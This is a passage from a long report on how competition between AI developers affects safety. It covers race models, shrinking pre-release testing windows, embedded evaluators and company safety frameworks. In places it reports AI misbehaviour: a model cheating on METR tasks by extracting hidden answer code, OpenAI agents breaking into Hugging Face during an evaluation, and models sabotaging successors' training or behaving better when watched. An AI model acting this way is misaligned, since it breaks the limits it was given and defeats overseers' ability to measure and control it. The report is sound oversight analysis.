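Below 50%, releasing immediately is also the most profitable joint choice. In the first two regimes, the distortion occurs only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. The percentages look high because the liability is so small, and a larger liability would lower the first threshold. In this comparison, only the firms lose from waiting too long. When the harm to society is severe and both periods count equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

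### What liability can and cannot correct

The firm in this model ignores part of the harm it does, which economists call a negative externality. It also ignores part of the good, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If λ is the chance that a model is unsafe and customers gain C for every dollar of profit, the firm wants to release when

(1 − λ) × 1 > λL,

while society as a whole benefits when

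(1 − λ)(1 + C) > λD.

The two conditions are the same if L = D/(1 + C). A single firm then makes the right decision by looking only at its own profit. If customers gain $3 for every dollar of profit and an unsafe model does $40 billion of harm, the right liability is $10 billion. Making the firm pay the full $40 billion would make it too cautious, since it receives only a quarter of the benefit.

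The firms in the example above faced that $10 billion liability and still raced when the first mover kept 70% of the market. Liability can make the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by moving first. A higher penalty could deter them. Both firms would wait if the expected loss were more than twice the $162 million gain, which requires a liability of about $12.2 billion. That would be too high for a firm without competitors.

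### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, but delays AGI.

Dividing the same total resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. A simple contest in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed helps explain why. A lone firm is certain to win, so spending more doesn't improve its chance. With two equal firms, either one raises its chance by about 0.5% for every 1% it adds to its spending. The increase is about 0.67% with three equal firms and 0.9% with ten. More competitors make spending on speed more rewarding, but most of the increase comes from the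 first few.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms still race. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if all goes well, and doom costs every firm $100 billion. If the chance of doom is 30% with two firms, the winner can expect to gain 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 billion. If the chance is 60% with four firms, the winner can expect to lose $20 billion.

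A firm still has no reason to leave the four-firm race. If it leaves and the danger stays the same, one of the others wins and the firm loses an average of 0.6 × $100 billion = $60 billion. If it stays, it has a one-in-four chance of winning, in which case it loses only $20 billion on average, so its overall average loss is $50 billion. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm can prevent it alone. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while continuing to develop it.

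More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of competitors is below the critical size, a richer firm may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk of doom, but above that size the extra money increases the risk.

The result on fragmentation depends on how researchers model the race. A year before the joint paper, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises with a second competitor, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Both papers associate danger with the loss of a monopoly, but their results differ on the effect of adding competitors after that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already form a market of at least three, so theory alone cannot show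 that a fourth leading developer would make AI more dangerous.

### The prize and the shared danger

A developer in these models has two reasons to go faster than all developers would jointly choose. It wants to win the prize, and it ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of each. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

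In Gan's baseline, finishing one month sooner is worth 2.75% of a laboratory's expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 points come from getting its money earlier and 2.5 points from better odds of winning the prize. If the total danger falls by V when all three laboratories slow down by a month, one that slows down alone reduces it by only V/3. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%.

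Laboratories that choose a common speed compare the whole of V with 0.25%. One of them will win the prize anyway, so the prize gives them no joint reason to hurry. They accept a delay for one thirty-third of the safety gain that a racing laboratory would require. Gan calculates what happens when each reason to race disappears:

| Reasons to race | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
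|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 75% |
| Only the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| Only the ignored danger to others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common speed) | 0.06% | 6% |

Each reason multiplies the effect of the other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger has less to deter it from pursuing the prize, so removing either reason slows the race a great deal.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend 50% on research. That choice is part of the reason the contest matters more than the ignored danger in the results. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common speed, compared with 65% in the baseline. The payoffs also leave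 out what laboratories earn from customers along the way. Slower research would free computing power to serve customers, so the payoffs overstate what laboratories would lose by slowing down.

Gan's results on the number of competitors mostly agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When Gan's model holds the total danger at a given research share fixed as laboratories join, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

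The two papers differ more on whether one careful firm can slow down the others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a believable commitment to safety by slowing down as well. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize is compared with the value each laboratory keeps if it loses. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Below those levels they speed up. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so with three laboratories, a little restraint by one has no effect on the others.

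Gan also seems to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, equal capability leads to no safety at all. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn are always level, yet they slow down to the speed they would jointly choose. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by cutting safety, while no one can get ahead when every advance reaches everyone at once. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal, since developers usually keep their newest methods secret and publish older models.

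### When a rival can respond

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even a large danger may not stop a race. Suppose a firm is certain that its rival will deploy a dangerous system if the firm doesn't. Deploying first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20 if no catastrophe follows, and both are worth 0 if one does. The chance of catastrophe, p, is the same in both cases. The firm's expected payoff is then 100(1 − p) if it deploys first and 20(1 − p) if it comes second. The first amount is larger whether p is 1% or 90%, so the size of the danger doesn't affect the choice.

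That argument depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop this assumption. In their model, two firms watch each other continuously and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

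Suppose racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety knowledge makes them grow by 4%. If racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster below 6%, both firms earn more by racing, so they would race even if they could make a binding agreement to slow down. Above 6%, both would earn more if both kept pace with safety knowledge, but each still has a reason to race, because a firm that gets ahead also takes profit from its rival.

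Fudenberg and Koh find that whether racing or restraint is stable depends on the level of risk. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both are stable, as in the stag hunt. At high risk, only restraint is stable, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival to hold back too, for fear of disaster. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, since the firms give up less by waiting for it.

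The model also reverses the 2013 finding that information about rivals makes teams less safe. If firms can hide progress until they deploy it, one of them can build a large lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams chose only once, so they could use information only to judge how much safety they needed to give up. In a longer contest, firms can also use it to notice and respond when a rival starts to pull ahead. The newer result is therefore more relevant to today's developers, which see one another's releases every few weeks but often know little about what their rivals use internally.

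### Which assumptions matter

The models differ on three points that largely determine their results:

| Model | What safety costs | Harm to the firm that causes it | Can it undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability, one for one | Loses everything | No |
| Choi and colleagues | One period's delay | Pays liability, part of the total harm | It can stop further harm by withdrawing the model |
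| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed | Suffers doom with everyone else | No |
| Gan | Time before reaching the prize | Loses its whole stake | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Growth in profits | Loses all future profits | No |

The most important assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that precautions reduce capability. Without it, every team would choose complete safety. The assumption is too simple for current products, because customers also want models that follow instructions and don't make dangerous mistakes. Rivalry can make developers more careful about that kind of safety. The assumption is more realistic for a month of tests for rare but catastrophic behaviour, which delays sales and which customers may never notice. Developers could test the assumption by training two versions of a model, with and without a particular precaution, and comparing their abilities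 and release dates. A more direct test of the model's formula, s = Δ/e, is whether the same company takes more precautions when its lead is large than when a rival is close.

Liability can deter a firm only if the firm would survive to pay. In every model except that of Choi and colleagues, a firm may race even though it would lose everything if it caused a disaster, and a fine would add nothing to that loss. Liability is better suited to harms such as a large data theft, where a company expects to remain in business and pay. Evidence for this would be companies testing for longer after a court or insurer makes such harms more expensive, while rivals that don't face the change continue as before.

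In Choi and colleagues' model, early release is a useful experiment because the developer can reverse it. OpenAI was able to withdraw its overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, so users' experience was a useful, though unpleasant, test. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, and nobody could reverse a system's escape from human control. In such cases, a release can still reveal that a model is unsafe, but the developer can't then stop the harm. Records of past withdrawals would show how much harm continued after a developer acted.

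In Choi and colleagues' model, whether firms race depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. One could measure this advantage by tracking two equally good AI models released a few weeks apart to see what share of customers the earlier one keeps. The available evidence is mixed. The quick turnover of models on Vercel's gateway suggests a small advantage among software developers. Among consumers, ChatGPT still had about 63% of the combined share of ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2026, though its brand and longer head start also contributed.

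The effect of the number of firms is the hardest to test. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the share of resources spent on safety falls when the same total is divided among a larger number of serious competitors. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish comparable figures for safety spending, and new competitors have arrived while budgets grew much larger and models became more capable. It would be useful to compare the share of its research budget that one company spent on safety before and after a rival caught up with it or dropped out.

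## Time and access for safety testing before release

If rivalry makes developers less careful, one likely effect is less time for safety testing. GPT-4's testers had months, while most outside evaluators since then have reported having between three days and three weeks. Those periods have not shrunk steadily, however, and little is public about how long developers' own staff spend on testing.

### From finished training to launch

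Developers start testing a model before training ends, using copies called checkpoints that they save along the way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes repeated evaluations, followed by a decision on which safety level the model needed. OpenAI wrote that alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, could block the company's own staff from using GPT-6 Astra.

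Safety tests check what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon; how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users; and how well its safeguards hold, such as whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its restrictions) works. Outside evaluators then repeat some of these tests or add their own, usually through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models scheme against their developers.

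When a test finds a problem, the developer can train the model further, filter dangerous requests or limit who gets access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the company launched the model with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block. A strict filter inconveniences some customers without delaying the launch.

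After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model and reports its tests in the system card. The developer chooses what to include, but some cards contain unflattering results. For example, in one set of agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

### The dispute of spring 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week for its o3 model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted this with six months for GPT-4 and quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

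OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Critics also objected that the company tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final models, and OpenAI answered that the two were basically identical.

Comparing six months with a few days is somewhat unfair, since the six months covers a whole testing programme and the few days cover individual testers. METR, for example, had about three weeks to test o3. But OpenAI's reply did not address the tester's point about GPT-4, because automation speeds up known tests more than it speeds up the discovery of unexpected abilities.

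System cards also came late or not at all that spring. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depended on a label the company had chosen, but the label does not change the risk to users, who can number in the millions even for an "experimental" model.

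Anthropic and OpenAI have since published cards promptly for their main models. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model launched.

### How long outside evaluators have had

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on use.

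A cap on tokens per minute can matter as much as the number of days of access. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 500 tasks ten times each, and each run takes 200,000 tokens, for a total of one billion. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the work takes about a week. If three groups with the same workload share that allowance equally, each needs about three weeks.

Published testing periods allow a partial check of the testers' complaint. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected periods from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026, using an AI model and spot checks. For September, METR (2026) gives the period for Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) gives the period for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less reliable because it comes from the blog of MindStudio, a software company that took no part in the tests.

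| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Up to 7 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
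| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | About 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The large drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Since then, METR's testing periods have lengthened from about a week to two or three weeks. But UK AISI and Apollo have had less time in 2026, which fits what testers told Axios. The table omits many tests because nobody published their length.

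Nearly all recent testing periods are shorter than experts recommend. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. The testing period for GPT-5 came closest, since METR first had access four weeks before launch.

### What a short test can and cannot do

A shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less testing, because tests can run in parallel. A set of 1,000 one-hour tasks would take six weeks if a model did them one after another, but ten hours if 100 copies worked at once. Many new releases also differ only slightly from earlier models. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in tests of chemical and biological risk, so much of what Anthropic had learned three weeks earlier still applied.

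Evaluators can also start testing on an earlier checkpoint. METR (2026) tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Testing early leaves time to act on the results, but later training can change a model's behaviour.

Some testing still takes weeks no matter how many chips are available. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without that assessment. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help are also hard to speed up, because people have to do the work.

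Interpreting the results can be slow too, as METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

- Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours.
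- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. With two more weeks, it could have written new tasks or read more of the transcripts, though it might still not have found a clear answer. It had a similar difficulty in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026).

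Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a short test. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, the behaviour could occur 10,000 times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests.

Fixing the problems that tests find also takes time. If testing takes five days, a fix three, and retesting another five, the developer needs 13 days. With a ten-day limit, it has to skip most of the retesting. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. That was enough time to stop the release, but probably not to retrain the model and test it thoroughly again.

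Outside review of a company's reasoning takes even longer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. A staff survey was too small and coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its review in May, three months after the release of Opus 4.6. When a company replaces its models about every eight weeks, a review like this can improve the next report but comes too late to affect the launch.

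### Testing during training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a longer test of the finished model would miss some of the worst risks. A model can do harm while the company trains it or uses it internally, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an outsider with API access can't inspect those. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

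Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that public release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The behaviour arose well before any final checkpoint existed.

Apollo would do some of the extra work it recommends, but the incident supports its argument. Models tested during training still need a final test, because criminals who want help with a cyberattack usually get access only after the release, and the safeguards meant to stop them may not be ready until shortly before it.

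METR had already tried assessing companies without waiting for a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly depended on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR made no changes that it considered problematic, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

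In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared the plan to having supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

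*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR may disclose any such removal and whether its findings depended heavily on the removed material. METR made such a disclosure in its November assessment of Anthropic's research, so readers at least knew that most of the key evidence was missing.

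OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, whose work is narrower:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
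- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

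Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because those may be OpenAI's strongest models, and they are the ones Apollo worries about most.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

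OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that the access it has isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree on broader access in early 2027.

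Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is stronger than the charge that it is too close to AI companies. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR has no legal power to stop a release. The charge of closeness is harder to assess. Donations fund METR, but AI companies have given it free access to models and tokens. Its review of Anthropic's February report shows that it is willing to criticise the company in public.

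### Is rivalry the cause?

Some releases fit the idea that close competition shortens testing. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4, when it had no close rival. UK AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day in February 2026 that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo reportedly had about three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which came out in the first week of September, a crowded week for model releases.

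Other releases don't fit the idea that competition shortens testing. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in 2024, no rival had a comparable reasoning model on sale, yet METR had only six days to test it. METR had three weeks for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. It had ten working days for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched in a busy September week for releases, and the same for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

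These comparisons are weak evidence either way. Different evaluators did different work, and they knew much less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from Opus 4.6. Companies may also be more willing to disclose long tests than short ones. Since early 2025, most leading models have come out within a few weeks of a rival's, so there are few releases without close competition to compare them with. Scarce computing power could also shorten tests even if companies were in no hurry, because evaluators need chips that could otherwise serve customers.

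Fortune (2026) reports that the US government asked for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, so its length is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would have waited on its own. A June executive order directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access. If every leading developer used the system for the same length of time, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

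Internal records would be much better evidence than launch dates. If they showed that a company set a release date, then cancelled planned tests after learning that a rival was about to launch, the link between competition and reduced testing would be hard to dispute. The Financial Times' sources described pressure of this kind at OpenAI in 2025, but no developer has published the schedules that would confirm it.

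Rivalry can also lead companies to open up. According to Mowshowitz, Altman promised access for embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge.

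## What company policies, customers, courts and investors do to safety standards

Outside evaluators can criticise a release, but the developer decides whether to go ahead. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all discuss in their frameworks what happens if rivals are less careful. Customers, courts, shareholders, employees and governments can also penalise carelessness, and some have begun to.

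### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions for doing so:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
- It must announce publicly that it is making an adjustment.
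- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk, the highest level in its framework, if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium" risk.

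The third condition depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other models already pose. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, a second one adds less danger than the first. But each company judges for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. If five developers in turn each accept a 10% increase, the total risk rises by 61%.

The fourth condition limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to keep its safety standards above those of the rival that triggered the clause. It also means that the least careful developer's standards determine how far the others can lower theirs.

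### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was stricter. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

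Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

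The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, but it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers from stealing or misusing a model.

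Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay until it does |
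| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The first two promises may therefore apply soon.

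These promises leave out the most likely case, a close race against a rival with weak or unknown safeguards. OpenAI's best model is too close to Anthropic's for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. Game theorists consider such a race especially dangerous, but Anthropic has not promised to delay in one. It writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

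Anthropic made it harder to use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve its risk reports. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards.

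Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy so far. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies to critics that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair reading of the text, but Anthropic no longer has to break or rewrite a public promise when it wants to release a dangerous model, as it would have under the old policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments but credits it for admitting this openly, well before any such release.

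### Google's version and OpenAI's changes since August

Google has no clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but it wrote in its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

Theft of model weights illustrates Google's point. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 19%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls to about 12%, and if both do, it falls to 4%. Google's "only" is too strong, because one developer acting alone still reduces the risk, but most of the benefit requires both to act.

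Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a governance body inside the company must approve a written safety case before general release. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the new version is better than the old one but that its governance section is thin, because Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

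OpenAI has become stricter since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

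In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

OpenAI did not mention the rival clause when it announced its August changes, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive the revision. The company also kept releasing models quickly. It decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. It may have had the safeguards ready by then, so the dates alone don't show whether competition hurried the launch.

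### Has any company used its exception?

OpenAI appears not to have adjusted its safety standards, since it would have to announce an adjustment publicly and no such announcement is known. In July Anthropic said the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI may have had grounds to use its clause. It has treated its own models as high-risk in cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by October the open-weight GLM-5.3 was only months behind the best closed models in that field. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless tightened its controls that autumn. In September Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon while its rivals' best models were on sale, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

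Anthropic removed the rule, so it has less need of an exception. Competition led it to change its policy before any rival made a dangerous release, and a count of invoked exception clauses would not include that change.

The main argument for such clauses is that a careful developer may make the world less safe by stopping. Suppose a careful developer handles half of all AI use and causes one serious incident a year, while its careless rivals handle the other half and cause four. If the careful developer withdraws and all its customers move to the rivals, the total rises from five incidents a year to eight. The argument is weaker for a short delay, since many business customers would wait, and for dangers that come from building stronger models, since a developer that pauses its training removes one source of them.

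The argument against such exceptions is that one company's use of them can lead another to do the same. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards to answer a rival, Google could cite OpenAI's decision to justify loosening its own. Each company also has to judge the others from outside, and a company in a hurry can usually find a competitor that looks careless.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safety standards if a rival's are lower. Anthropic's second promise commits it to raise its standards to match those of more careful rivals, which is the assurance a developer in a stag hunt needs before it can safely wait. Rivals could rely on this promise more if companies were able to check one another's safeguards, which embedded evaluators may eventually make possible.

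### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can reward safety. Its president, Daniela Amodei, made this argument at a WIRED event in December 2025, comparing a developer that publishes its model's failures to a carmaker that publishes crash tests. In this view, businesses want a model that is capable and reliable, so the safest developer wins customers and the others have to catch up.

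Anthropic's high prices and its lead in business spending fit the argument, but Claude Fable 5.2 is also the most capable model, and buyers may be paying for its capability.

A large buyer has also punished a developer for restricting how its model is used. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain restrictions on military use of Claude. The journalist Hayden Field reported that Anthropic sued, and that the department told the court Anthropic might disable or alter its model during operations if it felt its "red lines" were "being crossed". Military buyers may care more about controlling a model than about its developer's caution.

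In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table sets its results beside each developer's share of business API spending in Menlo Ventures' September survey:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 31% |
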